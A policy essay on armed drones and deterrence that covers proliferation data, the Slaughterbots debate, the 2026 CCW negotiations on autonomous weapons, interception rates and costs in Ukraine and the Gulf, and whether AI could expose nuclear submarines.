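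Between October 2023 and late January 2024, Iranian-backed militias attacked American troops in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times without killing a soldier, and the United States responded with a few limited air strikes. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. President Biden blamed Iranian-backed militias that day. Two days later, the most powerful of them, Kataib Hezbollah, announced that it was suspending its attacks. On 2 February, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets. Attacks on American troops in Iraq and Syria then almost stopped for several months.

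The Americans knew roughly as much about the militias in December as they did in February, but by February more people had died. The threat also worked indirectly, since Iran's government apparently urged the militias to stop. But the United States did not strike Iran itself, although it said that Iran had armed and funded the group and that the drone was Iranian-made. A sponsor in that position learns that it can lose some of its clients' fighters and depots, but probably nothing of its own.

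## Data on who has armed drones, and attempts to limit them

The number of governments and groups that own armed drones partly determines how often a victim will have to weigh punishing a sponsor against punishing its clients. Several researchers' counts of these owners differ enormously, depending on what they define as an armed drone.

### Governments with large armed drones

Armed drones killed at least 943 civilians in six African countries between November 2021 and November 2024, according to Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery*. The governments had imported the drones, mainly from Turkey, China and Iran. In one drone strike in December 2023, Nigerian forces acting on faulty intelligence killed at least 85 people at a religious festival.

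The British group behind that report also lists the states that own such aircraft. It counts only reusable, remotely piloted drones that fly at medium altitude for many hours, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. In May 2022, 26 states had armed drones of this kind, although four of them may not have had any in working order. The number rose to 34 in March 2023 and 48 in early 2025, and at least five more states had signed contracts. By comparison, nine countries have nuclear weapons after more than eighty years.

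This list leaves out the one-way drones that Iran and Russia launch by the thousand and the adapted camera drones used in Kherson, so a country could own a million small drones and not appear on it. Nobody has a comparable list for those drones, and such a list would probably include most of the world's armies.

Turkey was the first supplier for 23 of the 48 countries. Almost all the countries that joined the list between 2013 and 2018 had bought from China. One government's refusal to sell therefore achieves little, because buyers go elsewhere.

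| Count | States on the list | Had struck in other countries | Had struck at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| March 2023 | 34 | 12 | 11 |
| Next update | More than 40 | 12 | 15 |

This list includes owners that have never attacked anybody, so it gives some idea of how often owners hold back. Between the first and last rows, at least 14 states joined the list, but the number that had struck abroad rose by only one, while the number that had struck on their own soil rose by six. This is roughly what we would expect if the threat of retaliation deters states, since a neighbouring state can hit back and a village in rebel territory can't.

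But the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that many new owners bought drones to fight insurgents at home and had no disputes with other countries. Drone Wars UK thinks a few, such as Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan, bought them mostly for prestige. The figures also leave out one-way drones, which have done much of the cross-border damage.

### Armed groups

The earliest recorded armed drone attack by a non-state group was in 2006, when Hezbollah launched three drones, according to Haugstvedt (2024). Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed of Texas Tech University have since assembled some of the most detailed data on such groups. Chávez and Swed (2020) point out that only three groups, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, used military-grade drones, and that Iran sponsors all three. When they included commercial drones, they found a much larger and more varied set of users. In *Violent Nonstate Exploitation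 of Commercial Drones*, they date this wider use to around 2013 and find cases in every region except Antarctica.

For *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed collected data on 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019 and looked for traits shared by those that adopted drones. Groups were more likely to adopt them if they were sponsored by Iran, carried out frequent attacks or were involved in the drug trade. The strongest predictor was having ties to other groups. Groups may teach one another, in which case putting pressure on a few teachers might slow the spread. It could also be that well-connected groups tend to be richer and more capable, and would have bought drones anyway.

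This research counts filming, scouting and propaganda as "using drones", so its figures overstate how many groups attack with them. Many African groups began with scouting, and *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes how they moved on to attacks. More than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

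*Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* (Swed, 2019) explains that the Texas Tech project, which released a new version of its dataset in 2026, collects its data from news reports, social media and other open sources. Drone use that groups keep quiet is therefore likely to go unrecorded. Data on Mexican cartels have two other problems. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, describes a dataset of cartel drone incidents in which 136 incidents, more than half of the total, are not attributed to any group. The count for one cartel, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, rose from 6 in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and fell to 2 in 2025, but 15 of the 20 incidents happened within 72 hours in March, so most of the apparent rise and fall comes from that short period.

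Other projects collect data on deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden gives low, best and high estimates of the deaths in each event. It distinguishes civilians killed in fighting between two sides from civilians whom one side attacked directly. It also records who flew the drone separately, since that may be an ally of the government or group doing the fighting.

### The Slaughterbots exchange, eight years on

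These counts can't show how many people an armed group could kill, a question Scharre and the makers of *Slaughterbots* argued about in 2017 and 2018. Scharre opened the exchange on the CNAS website and in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, calling the film "very much science fiction". Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all connected with the Future of Life Institute. The two sides agreed on what was technically feasible, as Scharre stressed in his second piece for CNAS, but disagreed about what governments and terrorists would do with it.

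Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell worried less about governments' intentions. He told Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) that prototypes were already possible and that mass production, the remaining barrier, would follow if such weapons stayed legal. Russell has been closer to right about the production of small drones. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024 and Russia perhaps 1.5 million, most of them small, and both armies use them to hunt individual soldiers. Scharre has been right so far about their purpose, because no government is known to have built a fleet to wipe out a city.

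Unlike the drones in the film, those in Ukraine also need pilots. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that most were still remotely controlled and weren't really working together. As long as each drone needs a pilot, a massacre with ten thousand drones needs a great many willing people. The two cases of autonomous killing reported in 2026 suggest that this limit is weakening, but one involved about ten drones and the other about six.

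The two sides also disagreed about whether governments could keep such weapons from terrorists. Scharre thought governments could mostly control military-grade weapons, but not crude home-made ones. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he compared the home-made kind to the cars that terrorists drive into crowds and called the technology "already too ubiquitous to stop". Russell accepted that no spy agency could find everyone making a few drones, but he feared that legal factories would make swarms as easy to get as assault rifles.

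Scharre was right about the crude weapons, as Chávez and Swed's data show. His confidence about military ones looks less justified, because governments have given them to armed groups, though they have seldom lost them to thieves. A Hezbollah drone killed four Israeli soldiers at a training base in October 2024, and Hezbollah owes much of its drone force to Iran. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army since 2023, has attacked cities with long-range drones. Investigators have traced some of the RSF's weapons to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming it.

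In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) expected non-state groups to launch larger, more autonomous drone attacks and eventually use true swarms, but probably not on a scale that would justify calling the drones weapons of mass destruction. That forecast has held up well, although the attacks have become very deadly. On 5 October 2023, drones bombed a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, killing at least 89 people by the government's count and more than 100 by others. In September 2025, an RSF drone killed more than 70 people at a mosque in the besieged Sudanese city of El Fasher. That December, drones hit a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi, also in Sudan, killing over 100 people, many of them children, in an attack the army blamed on the RSF.

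The RSF is closer to an army than to the terrorists in the film, and it holds territory. The Homs attack is more worrying. Nobody claimed it, and the Syrian government blamed unnamed terrorists with foreign backing. The government retaliated by shelling rebel-held Idlib for days, killing dozens of civilians who had nothing to do with the attack. The attackers may have escaped punishment.

### Deterring people with no territory

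In *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued against the common view that terrorists can't be deterred because they are irrational, too committed to their goals for any punishment to stop them, and impossible to locate and punish. They answered that most terrorist groups pursue political aims rationally. Even someone willing to die for a cause cares whether it succeeds, so a government can threaten the cause instead of the person.

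Their main example was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was fighting for self-rule in the southern Philippines. Because the United States could help or obstruct that aim, the group had a reason to keep its distance from al-Qaeda and its allies. Such a threat works only if the group can avoid punishment by changing its behavior. If a government means to destroy the group whatever it does, the group gains nothing by holding back.

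Trager and Zagorcheva also divided terrorism into the jobs it requires. A bomber may want to die, but the financier, the smuggler and the landlord usually don't. The Canadian political scientist Alex Wilner built on this in *Deterring Rational Fanatics* (2015). In the Afghan cases he studied, the Taliban's attacks became less competent after coalition forces killed their leaders. He also added a method he called delegitimisation, which means attacking the beliefs that make the violence seem justified. Ayman al-Zawahiri worried about this in 2005, when he warned al-Qaeda's commander in Iraq that filmed beheadings were reducing Muslim support for the movement.

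Autonomous drones weaken the part of this case that depends on the number of people involved. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack needs ten people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing his nerve or talking to the police. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. If drones cut the team to two, the chance rises to 81 per cent, even though the government's threats are as frightening as before.

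Ware (2019), in *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, expects terrorists to want autonomous weapons because they are cheap, effective and hard to trace, and because the attacker no longer has to die. That last point could also help deterrence, because a drone attacker who hopes to survive, unlike a suicide bomber, can be punished, provided the police can find him. Investigators have a better record after large attacks, but it is unclear whether that would hold for an individual attacker, since Lieber and Press's figures cover groups.

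Ware takes some hope from the fact that terrorists rarely use chemical weapons, cluster munitions and barrel bombs, even though they could obtain them. He attributes this partly to stigma, but says such norms are fragile and develop slowly. The rarity of chemical attacks may be due as much to the difficulty of making the weapons work, as Aum Shinrikyo found.

### The claim that nobody could hide a large fleet

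A reader of Choussat's essay thought building a fleet able to kill a city's people would take an industrial effort that intelligence services would notice. Russell made a similar assumption when he proposed a treaty with inspections, perhaps modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). He thought inspectors could detect secret mass production, even though nobody could detect a workshop.

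The claim is plausible for a group working alone. Someone ordering parts for 50,000 drones would leave purchase records and need somewhere to store the drones. But the world's civilian drone makers already produce millions, so an inspector would have to pick out a suspicious factory among many legitimate ones. The OPCW's record is also mixed. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, but Syria had kept weapons it did not declare.

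The stronger reply is that a group doesn't need a factory if a government will supply it with drones. Lieber and Press thought giving away a nuclear bomb would be too risky for any government, but governments routinely give drones to armed groups. The Houthis did not have to hide all their drone production in Yemen, because much of it took place in Iran.

This reply is strong for small attacks but weaker for enormous ones. A government that gave a group enough drones to kill 50,000 people would run nearly the risk that Lieber and Press describe, because few governments could have supplied them and the victim would not wait for perfect proof. It would also have to trust the group not to use the drones against somebody else. A sensible sponsor would instead hand over dozens or hundreds at a time, for attacks that each stay below the retaliation threshold, as Iran has done.

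Armed groups can also capture a government's weapons. Islamic State captured large stocks of American-made equipment when Iraqi troops fled Mosul in 2014, and the Taliban took far more when the Afghan army collapsed in 2021. Armies that now keep hundreds of thousands of small drones will presumably lose some in the same way.

### Controls on uranium and controls on motors

Nuclear weapons are easier to control than drones mainly because they all need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Very few people have a peaceful use for large amounts of either, and producing them takes large, expensive plants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency audit nuclear material in more than 180 countries, and suppliers have agreed since the 1970s to restrict their exports. The system has failed at times. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North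 Korea for years before Western governments broke up his network in 2004. Even so, his customers were governments, and North Korea is the only one of the three that has built a bomb.

Small drones have no ingredient like that, because their motors, batteries and cameras also go into toys, farm equipment and phones. Nvidia computers turned up in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, although American rules forbid selling such computers to Russia.

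| | Nuclear weapons | Small armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| Essential ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None that is rare |
| Innocent demand for it | Very little | Enormous |
| Who can make the weapon | A few governments | Many governments and some groups |
| International controls | Binding treaty with inspections | Voluntary agreements among exporters |
| What controls can achieve | Keep most states and all groups from having a weapon | Raise costs, slow large purchases, help trace parts |

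Cost used to be another barrier. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, a 2020 post from the Future of Life Institute, puts the price of a small anti-personnel drone at perhaps $100 in mass production. It concludes that a large fleet could match a nuclear weapon in cost per death without the billions a country must first spend to develop a bomb. The price was a guess, since no one was selling such a weapon. The far larger drones used in Operation Spider's Web cost several times as much, but at under $1,000 each they were still affordable for a modest militia.

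Ware notes that the main export agreements, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, are voluntary. Seven Western governments founded the missile regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, so its strictest rules apply to weapons that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Those rules don't cover the Bayraktar TB2 drone, which carries about 150 kilograms. Iran and China don't belong to the regime, and in 2025 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules to sell more large drones.

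Controls on parts still have some value. The UN could link the Abqaiq wreckage to Iran partly because exporters had records of what they had sold there, so export records may help identify who made a weapon even when controls fail to stop an attack. Explosives are a better target for controls than motors because few people need them, and European Union rules already restrict the sale of some explosive ingredients to the public. Such controls are a form of denial applied long before an attack, and they work best against individuals and small groups, whom punishment deters least.

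### Geneva, November 2026

Russell and his colleagues wanted a treaty, and governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW, adopted in 1980, limits weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. Each of its five protocols covers one kind of weapon, and one of them banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

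In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, drafted and revised the text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

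Supporters of binding rules then tried to turn this into a mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

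The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, explains that the count includes states that were only open to negotiating. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons, and also raised procedural objections.

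*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way bit by bit. By Thursday, every working part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

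The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument, and only then will member states decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss hosts called this a significant step forward, while Tegmark, who had argued with Scharre in 2018, called it "an empty agreement". The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which required only elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule still applies, so either Russia or the United States can prevent the instrument from becoming binding. Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to negotiate them outside the CCW, as governments did in the 1990s with the ban on anti-personnel mines.

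### How an agreed rule could help deterrence

A ban can help deterrence, though it doesn't stop a determined attacker by itself. It sets a line in advance, so that crossing it brings a response that the same number of deaths would not otherwise bring. In the earlier example of a hundred small attacks, each attack brought the attacker a gain of 1 and an expected punishment of 0.5, because the victim punished only one traced attack in fifty. The attacker would break even if one in twenty-five were punished. If a rule led the victim and its allies to punish one in ten, the expected punishment would rise to 2.5, and the attacks would no longer be worthwhile.

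Gas in Syria is the best evidence that a line can have this effect. The gas attack at Douma killed about 40 people and brought Western air strikes. Barrel bombs and shells had killed many thousands of civilians in the same war without any such response. Governments responded to gas because they had agreed for almost a century that it was different from other weapons. But an attacker can also learn from a clear line what he can get away with, and the Syrian government went on killing people with explosives.

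A limit on weapons is useful only if everyone can see when someone has broken it, as they usually can with poison gas. Autonomy is harder to detect because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical from the ground. At Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian experts could tell which kind had been used only because they had the wreckage and could read the code. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons, an accused government could claim that a pilot had been in control, and the victim might be unable to prove otherwise.

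Scharre thinks a total ban is unrealistic, but he told Rodriguez that a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, as opposed to tanks or ships, might be achievable. Such weapons are less useful to armies and more repugnant to the public. Violations would also be somewhat easier to detect, since investigators can at least tell whether a drone attacked a vehicle or a pedestrian, though they would still need to show that no pilot had chosen the pedestrian. The law already clearly forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, but the Kherson drone crews broke it for months, on video, without being punished.

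Kallenborn proposes classing armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which would extend an existing distinction between WMD and other weapons. The legal effect would be small. He names three treaties that mention WMD without defining the term, and they mostly keep WMD off the seabed and out of space. Any further effect would depend on governments treating mass killing by drones as they have treated the use of gas.

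They might do so even if the most powerful of them never signed. The United States has not joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, but it has hardly used them since 1991. However, it agreed in November 2024 to send some to Ukraine, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. A rule about autonomous drones would face the same pressure from the start, because it would be introduced during a war.

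## Technical studies: stopping drones, and whether nuclear forces can still hide

A country that doubts a treaty will protect it can still try to shoot down enough drones that attacking it stops being worthwhile, which is called deterrence by denial. A country with nuclear weapons, or a protector that has them, can also threaten nuclear retaliation, provided that no attacker could destroy those weapons first. Both strategies depend partly on engineering. Recent wars have produced a lot of evidence about shooting down drones, but very little about whether nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

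### How many drones get through

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities mainly with Shaheds, Iranian-designed one-way drones that it now builds itself. Since June 2026 it has increasingly used a faster, jet-powered version. In October 2026 Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds of all types and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, or 75 per cent, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of the ordinary Shaheds but only 66 per cent of the jet-powered ones. Those rates imply that Russia launched about 3,900 jet-powered Shaheds, and that they made up about 1,300 of the 1,600 drones Ukraine failed to destroy.

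Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March, which halved the share that got through (Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Jet-powered drones then reversed this gain, and Ukraine has been catching up since. In the last week of November it stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of other drones, so 255 jets and about 70 others got through (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). By 6 December it was stopping 80 per cent of the jets (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, still called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation for us".

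These figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to err in either direction, since high interception rates reassure the public and low ones help Ukraine ask its allies for more weapons. The figures also count different things. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 intercepted Shaheds, similar drones and decoys, which is more than the number of Shaheds the armed forces say Russia launched. Decoys explain the difference, but shooting one down saves nobody directly. The ministry also counts more than 43,000 short-range drones stopped that month but doesn't say how many Russia launched, so there is no interception rate for the kind of drone used to hunt people in Kherson.

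The United Arab Emirates reported better results against Iran. In the first two days of the 2026 war it detected 541 drones and destroyed 506, according to a ministry statement quoted by Butterworth-Hayes on the trade site Unmanned Airspace. The other 35 fell inside the country, and the attacks killed three people. By 8 March the Emirates had destroyed 1,342 of 1,422 drones, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). The share destroyed then dipped to about 88 per cent on 9 and 10 March, and the ministry stopped publishing it after 11 March (NDTV's *The Curious Reason Iran Eased Down Its 'Drone Swarms' After March 9*). One expert told Breaking Defense that military secrecy may have been the reason. Because the country depends on trade and tourism, it also had an interest in not publicising a falling rate.

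| Defender and period | Drones | Share stopped, by the defender's count |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, March 2026 | All targets | 90% |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | Ordinary Shaheds | 89% |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 66% |
| Ukraine, early December 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 80% |
| Emirates, first two days of the war | Iranian drones | 94% |
| Emirates, 9 and 10 March 2026 | All targets | About 88% |

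Fainberg and Fadlon, in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, report that the Emirates' interception rate stayed above 95 per cent until the April truce, by which time the country had intercepted 2,256 drones. That rate is hard to reconcile with the ministry's figures for early March. Fainberg and Fadlon, who work at Tel Aviv University, acknowledge that censorship makes the claims difficult to check. Their figures stop at the truce, and by 12 July Iran was firing at the Emirates again (Reynolds 2026, *UAE issues missile alert and urges residents to seek shelter*).

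### What an interception costs

A Shahed drone costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000 (Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?*). A missile from the American Patriot system costs about $4 million (CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*). A defender who fires one Patriot at each Shahed therefore spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker.

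Bloomberg published a similar comparison for the Emirates, which the Emirati government called inaccurate. *In the skies over the Gulf* (2026), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, partly supports the government, because F-16 and Mirage fighters shot down most of the drones with air-to-air missiles. Patriots are better suited to ballistic missiles. But an air-to-air missile can easily cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the Emirates still paid far more to shoot down each drone than Iran paid for it.

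Ukraine intercepts Shaheds more cheaply with small drones that cost $2,000 to $4,000 each. According to CSIS, Ukrainian officials say that these drones succeed more than 60 per cent of the time and that the country made over 100,000 of them in 2025.

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 Shaheds at $35,000 each, or $35 million in all. The defender sends one $3,000 interceptor at each drone, and 60 per cent of interceptors succeed in every round. It sends a second interceptor at each of the 400 remaining drones, and a third at each of the 160 still flying after that. In total, the defender uses 1,560 interceptors, which cost about $4.7 million, and 64 drones get through.

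| Defence against 1,000 drones | Drones that arrive | Defender spends | Attacker spends per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Nothing | $35,000 |
| One interceptor drone each | 400 | $3 million | $87,500 |
| Up to three interceptor drones each | 64 | $4.7 million | $547,000 |
| One Patriot each, if every one hits | 0 | $4 billion | No drone arrives |

The last column matters most for deterrence by denial. The defence has made each drone that arrives about 16 times as expensive for the attacker. That should deter an attacker hoping to do $100,000 of damage with each arriving drone, but not one hoping to burn down a $50 million power installation.

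Real defenders will do worse than this. The calculation leaves out radars, crews and software. It also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but fog or a failed radar might spoil all three attempts. The 60 per cent figure is an official claim from before jet-powered drones came into heavy use, and faster drones leave less time for another attempt. Production may be less of a problem. Ukraine's forces were receiving nearly 950 interceptors a day in December 2025, or about 29,000 a month. At the rate in the example, October's 6,473 Shaheds would have required about 10,000. But the interceptors also have to be near the towns under attack when the drones arrive.

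A defender should compare an interceptor's price with both the drone's price and the damage the interceptor prevents. Firing a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone makes sense if the drone is about to hit a radar plane worth hundreds of millions. But the supply of missiles is limited. By August 2026 the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had depleted the world's stock of Patriot missiles, and some European countries were holding on to theirs, according to Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026). *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) reports Pentagon warnings about dwindling stocks of both Patriot and THAAD, a costlier system for stopping ballistic missiles. Drones can therefore help an attacker even if none reaches its target, by using up interceptors the defender needs against missiles.

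The United States and India have drawn the same conclusion as Ukraine and are racing to build interceptors that cost about $5,000 each (Stephen (2026), in *Iran war's new defence lesson*).

### What trials and combat have shown about other defences

Jamming disrupts the radio or satellite signals a drone relies on. Russia credited electronic means with part of its success at Khmeimim in 2018. Ukraine's air force has credited jamming with a large share of the Russian drones that went astray in late 2024 and 2025, although some of those were decoys.

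Guns are still useful against drones. Germany has sent Ukraine more than 50 Gepards, armoured vehicles with radar and twin cannon that it designed during the Cold War to shoot down aircraft. Their crews have destroyed many Shahed drones. But a Gepard can only hit targets within a few kilometres, and Ukraine does not publish a separate success rate for guns.

Lasers have done well on test ranges. In November 2025 the British government announced that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour, at about £10 a shot. Israel said earlier that year that prototype lasers had brought down dozens of drones during its war with Hezbollah. But the American army's head of procurement told senators in 2024 that 50-kilowatt lasers were proving hard to use on vehicles that have to keep moving, partly because of the heat they produce. A laser can also hit only one drone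 at a time, and cloud and dust weaken the beam.

High-power microwaves damage a drone's electronics and can hit several drones at once. In a demonstration in Indiana in August 2025, the American company Epirus brought down all 61 drones it faced, 49 of them with a single pulse. In a series of trials, British soldiers defeated more than 100 drones with a similar weapon, which had a range of about one kilometre and cost an estimated 10 pence a shot.

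Nets and fences are the cheapest protection. Ukraine hangs netting over roads that Russian drone crews watch, and a charity in Brittany has sent old fishing nets for this. The evidence that such barriers work comes mainly from the soldiers and drivers who use them. In the podcast interview *Why the Gulf States Need More Fences than F-35s* (Roberts and Anderson, 2026), David Roberts criticises the Gulf states for relying too much on sophisticated foreign equipment and recommends layers of simpler defences.

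In most of the trials, the testers chose the drones and knew in advance when and where they would fly, and manufacturers or governments with a product to promote announced the results. The interception rates from Ukraine are lower but more useful, because Russian forces were trying to defeat the defenses.

### Defending a base and defending a city

The British microwave weapon could cover at most about 3 square kilometres. Three or four could cover an air base of 10 square kilometres, but Kyiv covers about 840 square kilometres and would need at least 270. A base commander also knows what the attacker wants to hit, and can put aircraft in shelters and order everyone into a bunker. A mayor can do little of this for three million people, because they still have to go to work.

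Bases are still difficult to protect, because a few hits can do enormous damage. In the first month of the 2026 war, Iranian drones and missiles struck radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five Gulf countries, according to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026). Kuwaiti air defences also shot down three American F-15E fighters after mistaking them for enemies, which CSIS attributes to the difficulty of tracking such a crowded sky.

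A city can absorb more hits than a base, as long as the attacker is aiming at buildings. The Emirates' airports, ports and banks mostly kept working, which Fainberg and Fadlon count as the real success of the defence. But nobody has yet launched thousands of small drones at the people of a city, so the wartime interception rates are weak evidence of how a city would fare. If 10,000 such drones attacked, the defenders stopped 95 per cent and each of the rest killed one person, the defence would save 9,500 lives and 500 people would die. That defence would do far better than Brodie expected of defences against atomic bombers, but it would not deter an attacker satisfied with 500 deaths.

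Interception also depends on how far a drone has to fly. A Shahed flies hundreds of kilometres over territory the defender is watching, so several crews get a chance to shoot it down. They have almost no chance against a small drone that only crosses a river or a few streets. High interception rates are therefore reassuring mainly about attacks by states with long-range drones, which are also the attackers that punishment deters best. Air defence offers little against a handful of people inside the country, so denial has to come from the police.

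### Have drones overturned air defence?

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where many commentators had credited Turkish drones with transforming the battlefield. They concluded that the drones succeeded mainly because the other side lacked modern, well-coordinated air defences. In their view, air warfare was still a contest between hiding and finding, as it had been for decades, and still favoured the more skilled side.

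Calcara and colleagues' main examples were reusable drones that cost millions, which no army can afford to lose nine times out of ten. A Shahed is cheap enough that Russia can lose nine out of ten and launch thousands more the following month. They could not have tested this in 2022, and it makes their conclusion less reassuring than people took it to be, because air defences can now destroy most incoming drones and still leave a country under bombardment every night.

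But the events of 2026 support their wider claim that neither side keeps an advantage for long. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi describe the year's fighting in *A war of drones* (2026). Ukrainian crews flew nearly 55 per cent more interceptor missions in March than in February. In one week of May Russia launched about 2,500 drones, and the interceptors shot down so many that Russian attacks declined noticeably in the following weeks. Russia then sent about 350 jets in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine's leaders had failed to prepare for the jets, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall.

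For a few weeks in the spring, good defence seems to have reduced the attacks, as deterrence by denial requires. But Russia had other reasons to pause, including the time it needed to build a better drone, and it resumed the attacks with that drone. Iran did not stop even when the Emirates were reporting interception rates above 90 per cent. Fainberg and Fadlon think it was trying to exhaust the Emirates' interceptors more than to break through. The Emirates needed an emergency American arms package worth $8.46 billion, and Ukraine sent 201 military advisers to help them and two neighbours. In Snyder's terms, air defence has worked well as defence, because it reduced the harm, but much less well as deterrence.

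### Could AI find the submarines?

A country that cannot stop drones may instead rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which doesn't depend on stopping them. Amodei argues that very capable AI might undermine this threat too. He imagines millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel prizewinners in most fields, all working for one country. They might find and destroy nuclear submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons, or mount cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches. He doesn't claim that they could do these things, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume they couldn't. He thinks nuclear-armed democracies should make their forces more secure, without counting on this to solve the problem.

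Submarines matter most because they can be anywhere in a large part of the ocean, and light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation must find all of them at about the same time. Suppose eight American submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all eight is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of finding them all, the attacker would need a 99.4 per cent chance with each. A single missed submarine could carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads.

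This calculation's weak point is that it treats the eight searches as independent. If AI discovered a new way to detect submarines, the method would probably work on all of them, and the deterrent could quickly go from nearly safe to nearly useless. Smaller nuclear powers are also more vulnerable because they have fewer such submarines at sea. Britain usually has one on patrol, so an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of finding it would face retaliation from the sea only one time in ten.

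Experts disagree about how likely such a discovery is. In 2020, researchers at the Australian National University judged, without assuming superhuman AI, that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that AI might detect a submarine's faint wake or tiny changes in temperature. But he expects AI to help the side that is hiding too. A navy could send out underwater drones that imitate a submarine, and a government could feed false images into an enemy's satellites. He predicts that the lead will shift between finder and hider, and that no lead will last long or be easy to measure. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that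 even a country with superior AI would need to be almost certain of destroying all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before it would risk striking first.

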